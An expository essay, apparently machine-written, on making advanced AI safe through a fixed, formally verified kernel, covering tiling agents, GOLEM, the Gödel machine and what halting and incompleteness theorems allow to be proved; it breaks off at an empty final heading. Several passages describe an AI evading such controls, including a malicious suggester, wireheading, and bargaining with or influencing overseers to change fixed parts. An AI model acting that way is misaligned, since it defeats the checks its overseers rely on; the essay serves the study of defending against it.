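# Building an advanced AI around a fixed, formally verified kernel: what Gödel, Turing and Löb allow to be proved

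## What is the proposal, and what would have to be proved?

Formal verification means stating in mathematical language what a program must do, then proving that its code does it. One proposal for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe is to build it around a small program, the kernel, which the designers would specify in advance, prove correct and never change. A much larger learned part would grow around the kernel, made up of everything the AI acquires through training, through search, or by rewriting its own code. Nobody would try to prove anything about the learned part, but it could act only through the kernel, which would allow only actions that passed a test the designers had fixed at the start.

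This arrangement is appealing because it requires a proof only where one looks feasible. Nobody knows how to state in mathematics what a program that recognises faces or drafts contracts must do, so nobody can prove that such a program does it. A program that checks proposed actions against a rule is much simpler, and engineers have already proved the correctness of programs as intricate as the core of an operating system.

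Critics reply that theorems published by Kurt Gödel, Alan Turing and Martin Löb between 1931 and 1955 rule out the proofs the proposal needs. Whether they do depends on what has to be proved, and people on both sides of the argument often have different claims in mind.

### Where the idea comes from

The case for using proof in this way goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in California. In a draft chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky (2006) addressed the common objection that a sufficiently powerful AI could edit its own source code and delete any constraint its makers had put there. Yudkowsky answered that the ability to make such a change doesn't give the AI a reason to make it. An AI judges a proposed change by its current goals, and replacing those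 goals will usually look bad by that standard. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the point with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill if he knew it would make him want to kill people.

An AI with no motive to change its goals might still change them by accident when editing its own code, and Yudkowsky looked to computer chip design for a way to prevent this. A manufacturer cannot patch a chip with 155 million transistors after selling it, so it has good reason to prove the design correct beforehand. In the chapter's account, a human engineer picks the next lemma (an intermediate result on the way to the theorem), a theorem-proving program fills in the formal steps, and a simple verifier checks every step. In 2006 neither humans nor programs could do this alone, because the programs had too many possible proofs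 to search and no human could read ten billion steps without missing an error. Yudkowsky suggested that an advanced AI might combine both abilities when it modified its own code, and so stay "knowably stable in its goals" through a large number of changes, but he did not develop the idea in the chapter.

Testing each change can't easily show that an AI will stay safe through a very large number of them. Yudkowsky's *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) called for guarantees that would survive "a billion sequential self-modifications". If each change carries an independent chance p of disaster, the chance of getting through n changes unharmed is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at one in a million, an AI has only about a 37% chance of surviving a million changes, and practically none of surviving a billion. To hold the total risk over a billion changes to 1%, p must be about one in a hundred billion. Establishing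 a figure that low with 95% confidence would take some 300 billion trials without a failure.

In a 2005 mailing-list comment, reprinted in MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013), Yudkowsky observed that if a system of axioms is consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten. The axioms may be wrong, or the checking program may have a bug, and either fault could ruin everything at once. But these faults are common to all the steps, so they don't accumulate as the proof gets longer, and engineers can concentrate their scrutiny on a few places. Yudkowsky's *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)* (2013) aimed to avoid a significant separate chance of catastrophe at each self-modification, rather than to achieve absolute safety.

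The argument also relies on code running on a chip, which Yudkowsky and colleagues described as an "almost perfectly deterministic" environment. Exact reasoning therefore makes sense for how a program will rewrite itself, but mostly not for what happens in the outside world. They compared this to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. Nobody could have proved from its code that it would win, but an inspector could have established that it searched for winning positions and not losing ones. For the same reason, the 2008 post limited the guarantee to the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, excluding external consequences.

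In Yudkowsky's sketch, any part of the AI's code could change, so long as a proof came with the change. In 2013, MIRI mentioned a more modest option, in which only the "top" control layer of an early AI would be open to formal proof. An August 2014 essay from MIRI made a similar distinction. Occasional errors in a speech-synthesis module might be acceptable, but the core decision-making code, including the module that approves self-modifications, would need very strong assurance. The kernel proposal goes further by freezing that core. Two designs in this family are Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself when it can prove the rewrite worthwhile, and Ben Goertzel's GOLEM, which holds some components fixed while others evolve.

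Interest in proof as a route to AI safety continued after these early texts. In *Mathematics for Safe AI*, written for the British research funder ARIA, Dalrymple (2023) suggested that combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs might provide the missing assurance. In August 2026, ARIA moved this work into a broader area called Trust Everything, Everywhere.

### The logical vocabulary

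The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as axioms and rules of inference that generate new theorems from them. An axiom might be "x + 0 = x". A typical rule lets one infer "B" from "A" and "if A, then B".

A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, logicians write Sx for the number after x, so 1 is S0 and 2 is SS0. The axioms x + 0 = x and x + Sy = S(x + y) then give a short proof that 1 + 1 = 2: S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0) = SS0. Finding a proof can be extremely hard, but a small program can check a proof line by line. The kernel proposal depends heavily on this difference, because it lets the checker stay small however clever the learned part becomes.

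Both of those axioms belong to Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. PA also has axioms for multiplication and a principle of induction, under which every number has a property if 0 has it and n + 1 has it whenever n does. Induction lets PA prove, for example, that 0 + n = n for every n, where the other axioms would prove only the separate cases.

From here on, T stands for the formal system in which an AI proves things, and T is at least as strong as PA. Arithmetic matters even if the AI's work has nothing to do with numbers, because programs and proofs are strings of symbols, which can be encoded as numbers, much as a text file is already a long binary number. "This list of lines is a proof of φ in T" then becomes a statement about numbers, which T can express. The notation □φ stands for the statement, within T, that φ has a proof in T. If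 φ is "1 + 1 = 2", then φ is about sums, whereas □φ is about the existence of a proof. The two are easy to confuse, and much of the difficulty with self-trusting machines comes from the step from □φ to φ.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves a contradiction. Adding the axiom 0 = 1 to PA would make it inconsistent, because PA already proves that 0 and 1 differ. In standard logic an inconsistent system proves every statement, so an AI that reasoned in one could prove any action safe.

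Soundness is stronger than consistency, because it requires everything the system proves to be true. A toy system whose only axiom is "2 + 2 = 5", with no other facts about 2, 5 or addition, is consistent because nothing in it contradicts that axiom, but it is not sound. For an AI that acts on its theorems, soundness is the property that matters. Yudkowsky's 2005 comment made the reliability of long proofs conditional on consistency, but his 2013 post correctly made it conditional on the axioms being true.

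The last part is the specification, the formal statement of what a program must do. For a program that sorts lists, it might require the output to contain the same items as the input, in increasing order. If it required only increasing order, a program that always returned an empty list would meet it. Professionals make subtler versions of this mistake. MIRI gives the example of an encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979, with a proof that anyone who could decrypt its messages could also factor a very large number, which mathematicians assume to be infeasible. Ron Rivest soon pointed out that an attacker could break the scheme far more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choosing. Rabin's proof was correct, but the formal requirements did not cover that kind of attacker.

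### A kernel for two registers

A toy task illustrates how such a kernel would work. An agent controls two registers, which are storage cells inside a computer, and both start at 0. It must fill them with two numbers whose sum is 8 and whose product is 12. The answer, 2 and 6 in either order, earns 20 points. Leaving both registers at 0 scores 0 points, and this harmless default is called the null outcome. Any other pair loses 1,000 points.

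These stakes make guessing a bad policy. A program that is right with probability q gains on average only if 20q exceeds 1,000(1 − q), which requires it to be right more than 98% of the time.

A kernel for this task needs a definition of a safe action. Let Safe(a) mean that after action a, the registers either hold numbers with sum 8 and product 12, or both hold 0. The kernel's specification is that it carries out a only if it receives a valid proof of Safe(a) in T, and otherwise leaves the registers unchanged. The kernel is the verifier. The learned part is the suggester, which proposes actions and supplies proofs but cannot write to the registers.

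| The suggester proposes | Proof it supplies | What the kernel does | Final registers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write 2 and 6 | 2 + 6 = 8 and 2 × 6 = 12, so the action is safe | Checks each line and carries out the action | 2, 6 | 20 |
| Write 3 and 5 | 3 + 5 = 8 and "3 × 5 = 12", so the action is safe | Rejects the false line | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Write 6 and 2 | None | Nothing | 0, 0 | 0 |

The kernel does not need a method for solving the problem. The suggester might use the quadratic formula, try pairs at random, or run a neural network that nobody understands, and a mistake or even a deliberate trick would lead only to a missed opportunity. Such opportunities can be missed even when the suggestion is right. In the last row, writing 6 and 2 would have earned 20 points, but the kernel rejects the action because it comes without a proof.

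### Three different claims

Someone who talks of proving such a system safe may mean any of the following:

- (a) The kernel's code meets its specification.
- (b) Whatever the kernel approves is safe.
- (c) Whatever the kernel's successors approve is safe, where a successor is any agent that another agent builds, including a modified version of itself.

Proving claim (a) is ordinary program verification. For the registers, an engineer would have to show that the checking routine accepts only genuine proofs in T, and that no path through the code writes to the registers without passing that check. The kernel is a finite piece of code, so this is like proving a chip design correct. The work can be long and expensive, but it raises no special problem of self-reference.

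The result is also weaker than it sounds. Suppose a careless designer adds "3 × 5 = 12" to the axioms of T. The kernel will accept the proof in the table's second row, write 3 and 5, and lose 1,000 points, even though its code fully meets its specification. A bad definition of Safe would do similar damage. Yudkowsky distinguished technical failure, where a system does not work the way its builders think it does, from philosophical failure, where it works as they intended but they intended the wrong thing. Verifying the code removes one source of technical failure but does not prevent philosophical failure.

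Correct code ensures that if the kernel approves an action a, then a proof exists that a is safe, written □Safe(a). The goal is Safe(a), meaning that the action is in fact safe. Getting from (a) to (b) therefore requires the principle "if □Safe(a), then Safe(a)" to hold for every action the kernel might ever approve.

A single action poses no difficulty. Given the proof in the first row, T proves that writing 2 and 6 is safe, without any mention of provability. Claim (b) is harder because the word "whatever" extends it to actions that no one has yet proposed and proofs that no one has yet written. To assert it, an engineer must reason about T as a whole and conclude that its proofs can be trusted. Most mathematicians would readily accept this for Peano arithmetic, but they would be relying on their own belief in the axioms, not on a proof within T.

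In the register example, "safe" describes an actual outcome, which a proof can cover because the registers are inside the deterministic computer that T describes. For an AI that acts in hospitals or markets, a proof about outcomes is only as good as the model of the hospital or market it uses. Yudkowsky and colleagues held in 2010 that strong guarantees in such settings could cover what the system is trying to do, given its knowledge, but not the result.

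Claim (c) involves no outside engineer. Suppose that, instead of offering two numbers, the suggester proposes loading a new program, B, to fill the registers tomorrow. B searches faster but follows the kernel's rule of acting only on a proof in T that its action is safe. Before approving B, the kernel needs a proof that whatever B does will be safe. With two registers, one could run B in advance and look at the answer, but this is not possible in general, because a better searcher is built to find things its builder has not found. The kernel must therefore reason from B's design, which implies that if B does a, then □Safe(a). To conclude that a is safe, the kernel must again go from □Safe(a) to Safe(a), this time inside a proof in T. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this step only if it can also prove Safe(a) directly.

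B may also build another program, which may build another in turn. An engineer who hopes for a billion safe self-modifications cannot inspect the millionth version, which a much more capable predecessor will have designed on principles the engineer may not understand. The only workable argument is the general one that each version is safe because a safe version approved it. Every version in the chain must be able to use that argument, as must the engineer.

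Starting a program is an action like any other, so a kernel may let the learned part launch new agents that act on proofs of their own. Such a kernel needs (c) as well as (a) and (b), even if it never changes and so never builds its own replacement.

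## What designs have been put forward?

The register kernel only approves or refuses actions. An AI that keeps rewriting itself also needs a rule for which of its parts may change, and on what grounds. Goertzel's GOLEM and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine use nearly opposite rules. A third design, by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, holds constant only the standard of proof that an action must meet.

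### Goertzel's fixed architecture

Goertzel works on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He shared Yudkowsky's hope of proving that an AI would preserve its goals as it modified itself. Goertzel (2010), in *Chinese Parent Theorem*, suggested that the proof would be much easier if designers ruled out total self-modification and fixed an outline, or "meta-architecture", within which everything else could change. The title comes from a friend's joke that such a system needs a traditional Chinese parent to watch it from outside and nag it about its original goals. Goertzel later called the design GOLEM, for Goal-Oriented LEarning Meta-Architecture. It has seven components:

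| Component | What it does | Can it change? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal evaluator | Scores each possible future by how well it meets the goal | No; it sits outside the system |
| Historical repository | Stores the system's past states and actions, and data about its surroundings | It gains new records |
| Operating program | Governs what the system does at present | Yes |
| Predictor | Estimates how likely an operating program is to lead to a given future | Yes |
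| Searcher | Looks for programs that do well on a given measure | Yes |
| Tester | Works out how well a predictor would have forecast the recorded past | No |
| Metaprogram | Uses the searcher to find better searchers, predictors and operating programs, and divides computing time among these searches | No |

Suppose the system runs a greenhouse, and the goal evaluator scores a future 1 if the plants live and 0 if they die. The searcher finds several candidate predictors, the tester runs each on past records, and the metaprogram keeps the one whose forecasts were most accurate. The searcher then finds two candidate operating programs. The predictor gives the plants a 90% chance of survival under the first and 70% under the second, so the metaprogram installs the first. In general, it chooses the program P with the highest value of Σ Pr(W | P) × G(W), where the sum is over possible futures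 W and G(W) is the evaluator's score for W. The metaprogram can also replace the searcher with one that finds programs for which this sum is higher.

None of these replacements needs a proof, because GOLEM's fixed part compares estimates rather than checking proofs as the register kernel does. The designers would prove only one theorem, about the whole arrangement, before switching the system on.

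The theorem Goertzel conjectured is that a system whose goal includes, as a subgoal, keeping this architecture in place will keep it while pursuing the goal, provided that the goal evaluator works correctly and nobody tampers with the hardware. The idea resembles Yudkowsky's argument about Gandhi and the pill. The metaprogram will not install an operating program that would dismantle the metaprogram, because such a program leads to futures that score badly. Goertzel had partly completed a proof when he published the conjecture. Four years later, *GOLEM* (Goertzel, 2014) still offered only an "informal but careful argument" that the system may preserve its goals.

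The argument seems to need more than those two assumptions. The metaprogram will avoid a program that wrecks the architecture only if the predictor predicts the damage. But the tester scores predictors on the recorded past, and two predictors can give the same output for every past case but different outputs for something that has never happened, such as what an operating program would do if it gained control of the building's power supply. If any such damage counts as tampering with the hardware, which the theorem excludes, then the theorem leaves out much of the danger that the architecture is supposed to prevent.

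A commenter on the 2010 post wanted a proof that the system would not "wirehead", that is, tamper with its own scoring to give itself top marks. Goertzel answered that it could wirehead only by changing the architecture or the goal evaluator, so a proof that these stay the same would also rule out wireheading.

Goertzel expected the evaluator to be the hardest part. If it were built like the rest of the system, it would need an evaluator of its own, a "grandparent", and the series would have to end in something different, such as a person or hard-wired code. The evaluator would also have to update the details of the goal as the world changed while preserving the goal's spirit, which Goertzel considered very subjective. He suggested, among other options, that the evaluator draw on the combined views of a human population. He acknowledged that dealing with a superhuman AI would change what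 those people wanted, so the AI would be influencing the source of its own goals.

### Goals about goals

By 2024 Goertzel had turned against fixed parts. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024), he argued that in an AI at or above the human level, the adaptable parts will often find ways around limits that the fixed parts impose. Such an AI could also ask, bribe or bargain with people to change whatever it could not change itself. He proposed instead giving the AI a metagoal, which is a goal about how its other goals may change.

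The simplest metagoal requires each change in the goals to be smaller than the one before by at least a fixed factor. Write G(t) for the goals at time t, d for a measure of the distance between two sets of goals, N for the interval between comparisons, and c for a number below 1. The rule is then:

d(G(t + N), G(t)) < c × d(G(t), G(t − N))

If c is ½ and the first change has size 8, the later changes must be smaller than 4, 2, 1 and so on, and the goals can move at most 16 from where they began. If c is 0.9, the limit is 80. So the rule makes the goals settle, but not necessarily near their starting point, and it does not limit the size of the first change.

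Goertzel expects random events to keep nudging the goals, so that the changes settle at a small, steady size instead of vanishing. The limit of 16 then no longer holds, because small changes that never stop can add up. In this version the AI cannot modify the metagoal or the measure of distance, so the design still has an immutable part. Goertzel also describes versions in which both may evolve, and others that let the goals keep changing at a moderate pace, but he only sketches the proofs.

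The metagoal covers changes an AI chooses to make. Goertzel's essay *Goals That Grow Back*, from the time of the AGI-26 conference in 2026, also addresses changes the AI doesn't choose. A checkpoint that vets every deliberate self-modification, as a kernel would, doesn't protect against corrupted memory, forgetting or quiet tampering. Goertzel proposes weaving each goal so thoroughly into the AI's memories and decisions that it grows back after damage. The AI would still need a checkpoint, because a single approved modification could be large enough to destroy the goal along with everything it might regrow from.

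When an AI has both protections, its long-run drift depends on whether repair between changes removes more deviation than the next round adds. If repair always halves the deviation and each round of change and damage adds at most 1 unit, an AI that starts on target will stay within 2 units of it, however many changes it makes. Goertzel plans to measure the strength of repair by deleting a goal's written statement from a sandboxed copy of an AI and timing its return, but he had not yet run those experiments when he wrote the essay.

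### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine is the opposite of GOLEM in what it allows to change. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003, revised until 2006) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides on rewrites, as soon as it proves that the rewrite would be useful. When a reader asked in 2010 how GOLEM related to the Gödel machine, Goertzel called the Gödel machine "obviously infeasible".

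The machine starts with two programs that share its computing time. The problem solver interacts with the outside world and can be any existing learning algorithm. The proof searcher looks for a proof that some rewrite of the machine's code would increase a utility function u, which is typically the total reward the machine can expect over the rest of its lifetime.

The machine's formal system, which plays the part of T, contains the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability, together with axioms about the machine and its situation:

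- Hardware axioms describe how each step of computation changes the machine's memory. One of them might state that the counter holding the address of the current instruction goes up by 1 unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms assign values to inputs and costs to computation and outputs. For instance, a particular two-bit input might add 3 to the total reward.
- Environment axioms limit how the world may respond to what the machine does. They can be very weak, and might assume only that the world follows some computable probability distribution.
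- Initial-state axioms give the starting contents of memory, including the code of the proof searcher.
- Utility axioms define u.

Putting a full description of the machine inside the machine is not circular, because a program can contain instructions for printing itself.

The searcher runs small programs called proof techniques, which write the proofs. A technique can lengthen a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as adding an axiom, applying a rule of inference to earlier lines, or copying the current contents of part of the memory into the proof as an observed fact. These instructions cannot add an invalid line, so checking the finished proof is trivial.

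Schmidhuber's searcher tries every technique in turn, gives more time to the shorter ones, and doubles the total allowance in each round. If a technique would find a proof in f steps, the searcher finds one in at most a constant multiple of f steps. But that constant roughly doubles with each extra bit in the technique's code, so it is around 10³⁰ for a technique 100 bits long. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can rewrite its searcher to reduce this delay. The machine must still use the original, slow searcher to find its first useful proof, though the designers can make that proof easy to find by supplying helpful theorems as extra axioms.

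Besides a proof, a technique produces a program called switchprog, which would carry out the rewrite. The machine runs switchprog only after it has proved a target theorem of this form:

u(switch at time t₁) > u(do not switch at time t₁)

The time t₁ lies slightly in the future, to allow time for checking and switching. If enough time is left, the machine waits until t₁ and transfers control to switchprog, which may then overwrite everything except a few items reserved for the hardware, such as the clock.

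Schmidhuber's example of an easy case is a world where the best policy is to press a lever repeatedly, while the initial problem solver is still in a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose 1,000 steps remain and each press takes one step and earns 1 point, the most any step can earn. A candidate switchprog that needs 10 steps to install a lever-pressing program would earn 990. If the machine does not switch, it will earn nothing for the next 20 steps, because its searcher cannot finish another proof before then, so it can earn at most 980. The machine can therefore prove the target theorem without working out exactly what its existing program would earn.

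The machine accepts the first provable improvement, even if a better one exists. Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem states that, if the formal system is consistent, running the current switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to produce an alternative. This follows almost immediately from the target theorem, which compares switching now with everything the machine would do otherwise, including adopting any better rewrite it found later. In the lever example, a program might take only 5 steps to install and earn 995 if the machine had it now. But the searcher would need at least 20 steps to find it, and by then it could earn no more than 975.

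"Globally optimal" therefore means the best choice available to this searcher, as measured by its own utility function and axioms. The theorem assumes only consistency, but relying on it in the real world also requires soundness. Suppose an environment axiom states that every press of the lever earns a point, when the lever actually breaks after 50 presses. The system may still be consistent, and the machine will correctly derive that switching earns 990 points, but it will get only 50.

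Another worry is that a later version might stop requiring proofs and make a destructive change, since switchprog can replace the proof searcher. Schmidhuber replies that u already accounts for all later changes, so a proof that justifies one rewrite must cover whatever the rewritten machine does next. Löb's theorem may, however, limit what the machine can prove about a successor that relies on the same axioms. The utility function has the same protection, because the machine can replace it only if the replacement is provably better according to the old one. If only pressing a lever quickly matters, the machine may delete its proof searcher.

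Schmidhuber concedes that the machine must ignore any improvement it cannot prove, whether because its axioms are too weak or because the proof would take too long. One can construct environments in which it never proves a target theorem. He considers this a small loss, because where no proof exists "humans cannot do much either". But people adopt many improvements without proof. A programmer whose new sorting routine runs faster in a thousand trials will normally use it. Schmidhuber's earlier success-story algorithm similarly kept the self-modifications that had led to faster reward and undid the others. The Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025 also tests its rewrites instead of proving them useful.

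Schmidhuber designed his machine for optimal problem solving, and it needs a proof only when it rewrites itself. The initial problem solver acts on the world from the start, with no proof required. If the machine never finds a proof, it keeps running that program, even if the program is doing harm.

### A verifier and a suggester

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff extended the proof requirement to every action. Their 2013 draft paper is about tiling agents, which approve successors of the same design. It describes a split between a trusted verifier and an untrusted suggester, like the one in the register kernel.

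As with the registers, a suggester that finds no action, runs out of time or offers an invalid proof can cause only null outcomes. Even a suggester trying to cause harm would need a valid proof that a harmful action is safe, and no such proof exists if T is sound.

This protects people only if doing nothing is harmless. Registers can stay at 0 indefinitely, but an autopilot that finds no proof in time cannot safely leave the controls alone. The suggester must also be able to affect the world only through the verifier. If engineers read its rejected proposals, it can influence them without passing any test, and Goertzel's worry about an AI that bargains with people also applies.

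The verifier also does not choose among the actions that pass its test. If the definition of safety required only that the two numbers add up to 8, a suggester could get 3 and 5 approved and lose 1,000 points. Under the full definition, the worst that even a malicious suggester can do is earn nothing.

The same split can repeat in each successor. Program B, the faster searcher that would fill the registers tomorrow, could consist of its own verifier and a new suggester. The original verifier would need a proof that B's verifier approves an action only when it receives a valid proof in T that the action is safe, and that B has no other route to the registers. It would need no proof about B's suggester, which could be far larger and stranger than the old one. B's suggester could then propose a program C on the same terms. The suggesters may change completely over many generations, but every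 new verifier must meet the same short specification.

Faults in the suggesters therefore do not add an independent chance of disaster at each self-modification, which would make a billion of them dangerous. A bad suggester in the thousandth generation might leave its agent idle and halt the whole line, but it could not get a harmful action approved. The remaining risk lies in the verifier's code, the axioms of T and the definition of safety, which are the same in every generation.

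Approving B still requires the step that Löb's theorem obstructs, and the protection weakens when the verifier has to work with probabilities.

The three designs ask for quite different proofs, from different parties:

| Design | What is fixed | What must be proved | Who proves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOLEM | Goal evaluator, tester and metaprogram | The system keeps its architecture while pursuing its goal | The designers, once, before the system runs |
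| Gödel machine | No software permanently | Rewriting now has higher utility than carrying on | The machine, before each rewrite |
| Verifier and suggester | The standard of proof for approving an action | Each action is safe, including the building of a successor | The suggester writes each proof and the verifier checks it |

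## Do Gödel's and Turing's limits rule out a safety proof?

GOLEM, the Gödel machine and the verifier with its suggester all need someone to prove something about a program. Turing and Gödel showed that no single method can settle the safety of every program. People often object that this makes such proofs impossible, but a designer can still choose to build a program whose safety is provable. Doing so means giving up some safe programs that have no proof.

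### What the theorems state

Turing's halting theorem states that no program can correctly determine in finite time, for every program M and every input x, whether M eventually stops or runs forever when run on x.

If somebody had written H, they could use it to write a program D that takes the code of any program M, uses H to check whether M stops when given its own code as input, and then does the opposite. D runs forever if H outputs "stops", and stops if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H outputs about it, so H is wrong and cannot be the checker it was supposed to be. Because D is built from H, a different checker might be right about D, but it would fail on some other program.

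In the early 1950s Henry Rice extended the result to almost everything a program does. A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program outputs for each input, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. Rice's theorem states that for every non-trivial semantic property, no program can finish and answer correctly, for every program M, whether M has the property. The theorem applies to "never outputs a harmful instruction", but not to "has fewer than 100 lines of code", which concerns the code itself and can be checked by counting.

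Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, states that every consistent formal system F in which one can do a certain amount of arithmetic has at least one statement in its language that F can neither prove nor disprove. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against taking this to mean that there are truths nobody can ever prove. Any statement that F leaves open is provable in some other system, if only because one can add it as an axiom. The theorem also does not apply to some useful systems because they can express too little, such as arithmetic with addition but no multiplication, and the elementary algebra of the real numbers.

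Turing's result implies a version of Gödel's. Suppose that T is sound and that, for every M and x, it proves either that M stops on x or that M never does. A program could then decide halting by listing T's proofs until it found one that settled the case. No program can decide halting, so a sound T must leave some cases open. These all involve programs that run forever, because if a program stops, T has a proof of this that lists every step of the run.

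### From halting to harm

To apply these theorems to safety, critics construct a program that does harm exactly when some other program stops. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published a proof of this kind in 2021, and Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, relies on it to argue that complete control of a superintelligent AI is unattainable. The two registers are enough to show how it works. Take any program M and any input x, and write a new program W with two steps:

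1. Run M on x, without giving it access to the registers.
2. Write 3 and 5 in the registers.

If M stops on x, W goes on to the second step and loses 1,000 points. If M never stops, W never reaches that step and the registers stay at 0. So W is safe if and only if M runs forever on x. Anyone with a checker that was right about every program's safety could use it to decide whether any M halts on any x, by writing the corresponding W and checking it. Turing's theorem rules this out, so no such checker exists. In the version by Alfonseca and colleagues, a routine called HarmHumans() replaces the second step.

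The proof is correct, but it concerns a checker that must work on every program. A kernel's designers write their own program and can make it easy to reason about.

For every checker, there is a program on which it fails. It does not follow that there is a program on which every checker fails. Given any one program, either a checker that always answers "safe" or a checker that always answers "unsafe" will be right about it. Neither is any use, because a designer needs a reason to believe the answer, and for a suitable program the reason can be very short. Take this gate for the registers:

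1. Run the suggester for at most an hour, without giving it access to the registers, and read the two numbers it proposes.
2. If their sum is 8 and their product is 12, write them in the registers.
3. Otherwise, including when there is no proposal, write 0 and 0.

The gate writes to the registers in only two places. In step 2 it writes the numbers only after confirming that they have sum 8 and product 12, so the result is safe by definition. In step 3 it writes 0 and 0, which is also safe. This proof holds for every possible suggester because it uses no facts about the suggester.

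Suppose the suggester is a version of W that runs M on x and then proposes 3 and 5. It may be impossible to find out whether M stops, but the gate will write 0 and 0 either way. If the suggester instead runs M and then proposes 2 and 6, the score depends on whether M stops within the hour. So the uncertainty about M remains, but the gate ensures that it affects only how useful the system is.

For the same reason, an unpredictable AI can still have provable limits. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa et al., 2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in ways nobody can predict. The gate's designers also cannot predict what a clever suggester will propose, but they can still prove that the registers will end up with 2 and 6, in some order, or with two zeros.

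### Programs built to be checked

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) make a general case for building AI this way in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*. They accept that no program can decide whether an arbitrary AI is aligned, but stress that this doesn't rule out proving that particular AIs are. Designers could start with a finite set of components proved to have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This would allow them to build infinitely many systems, all guaranteed to have the property.

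One of Melo and colleagues' constructions is a filter. A judge function examines each output of an AI together with the input that led to it. If the judge returns false, the system replaces the output with a harmless substitute that the judge approves. The register gate is a filter of this kind. They acknowledge that the main practical difficulty is defining the judge, and that the substitutes may make the AI less accurate.

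The filter works only if the AI finishes its computation, since otherwise the judge has no result to examine. An ordinary neural network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers always finishes. If its input is also a fixed string of L bits, one could in principle decide whether it is aligned by running it on all 2ᴸ inputs and judging each result. With 32 bits, it is feasible to check all of the roughly 4.3 billion cases. With 100 bits, a machine that checked a billion cases a second would need about 40 trillion years.

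Melo and colleagues hold that guaranteeing that a system halts makes its other properties decidable, but this is true only if its inputs are also limited. Consider a program that receives a number n, runs M on x for n steps, and then writes 3 and 5 if M has halted or 0 and 0 if it has not. This program halts for every n, but it is safe for every n only if M never halts on x, so no method can decide the safety of every program of this form.

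Loops can also break the guarantee. A language model may never generate the token that ends its text, so engineers cut it off after a fixed number of steps. An agent that calls the model repeatedly may still run forever, and a judge that examines single outputs does not cover their combined effects. Melo and colleagues propose adding a counter that forces the whole agent into a final state after a set number of steps, which they compare to biological mortality.

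However, a safety proof does not always require the system to stop. Suppose the gate runs in an endless loop, handling one proposal each round. The registers are safe at the start because they both hold 0. If they are safe before a round, they are safe after it, by the argument already given. By induction, they are safe after every round.

When a system is too large to check case by case, engineers can sometimes check a simplified model instead, which is called finite-state abstraction. Suppose the gate numbers its proposals 1, 2, 3 and so on without limit, and so has infinitely many possible states. A model could ignore the count and the proposed numbers, and record only whether the gate is waiting, testing or writing, and whether the current proposal has passed the test. A program can follow every possible step between the model's six states and confirm that it never writes a proposal that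 has not passed. Every step of the real gate matches a step in the model, so the real gate never writes such a proposal either.

The method can raise false alarms. If the model leaves out too much, it may reach a bad state that the real program never could, and the engineer must then refine the model or go without a proof. Rice's theorem implies that no automatic method can avoid such failures for every program, but it does not prevent a method from succeeding on a particular program.

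### Safe, trusted and general

More recent papers apply the same theorems to advanced AI in particular. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, prove that no system can have all three of the properties in their title, which they define as follows:

- A system is safe if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is trusted if people assume that it is safe.
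- A system is an AGI if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

In the simplest version of the proof, a system A always finishes, and its task is to judge whether programs stop. Panigrahy and Sharan write a program that contains a copy of A and runs it on the program's own code. The program then runs forever if A answers that it stops, and stops at once if A gives any other answer.

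If A is safe, it cannot answer "stops", because that answer would be false. It must say something else, so the program stops. Anyone who trusts A can follow this reasoning and prove that the program stops. A human can therefore solve a problem that A cannot, so A is not an AGI.

The argument also applies to finite computers. For any time limit, say a trillion steps, Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program that will not stop within the limit. Anyone who trusts A can prove this in a few lines, but A must either run for almost a trillion steps or answer "don't know". They also prove a version for systems that give probabilities. If such a system always finishes and its probabilities are accurate to within 0.25, there is a program that stops with a probability of at least 99% but for which the system never gives an answer.

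The result depends on a demanding definition of AGI, under which the system must match humans on every problem, including problems about programs that consult the system and do the opposite of its answer. People would fail an equivalent test. One could write a program that runs forever if a mathematician named Alice ever certifies that it stops, and otherwise stops after her death. Everyone who trusts Alice could prove that the program stops, but she could not certify this without being wrong. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not arguing that human reasoning is superior, and that a system subject to their theorem could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

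A fixed kernel is meant to be safe and trusted in exactly the sense the theorem uses, so the theorem applies to it and shows that it is not an AGI, but it doesn't need to be one. The learned part can be as capable as its makers can make it, because nobody assumes that its claims are true. The theorem also assumes that the system is safe, so it can hardly show that safety is impossible.

The kernel has to turn down some harmless proposals. Suppose the suggester proposes a program that writes 3 and 5 if the kernel has approved it, and otherwise does nothing. A sound kernel will refuse it. The program is then harmless, but only because the kernel refused it, as people who trust the kernel can see.

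### Systems that change

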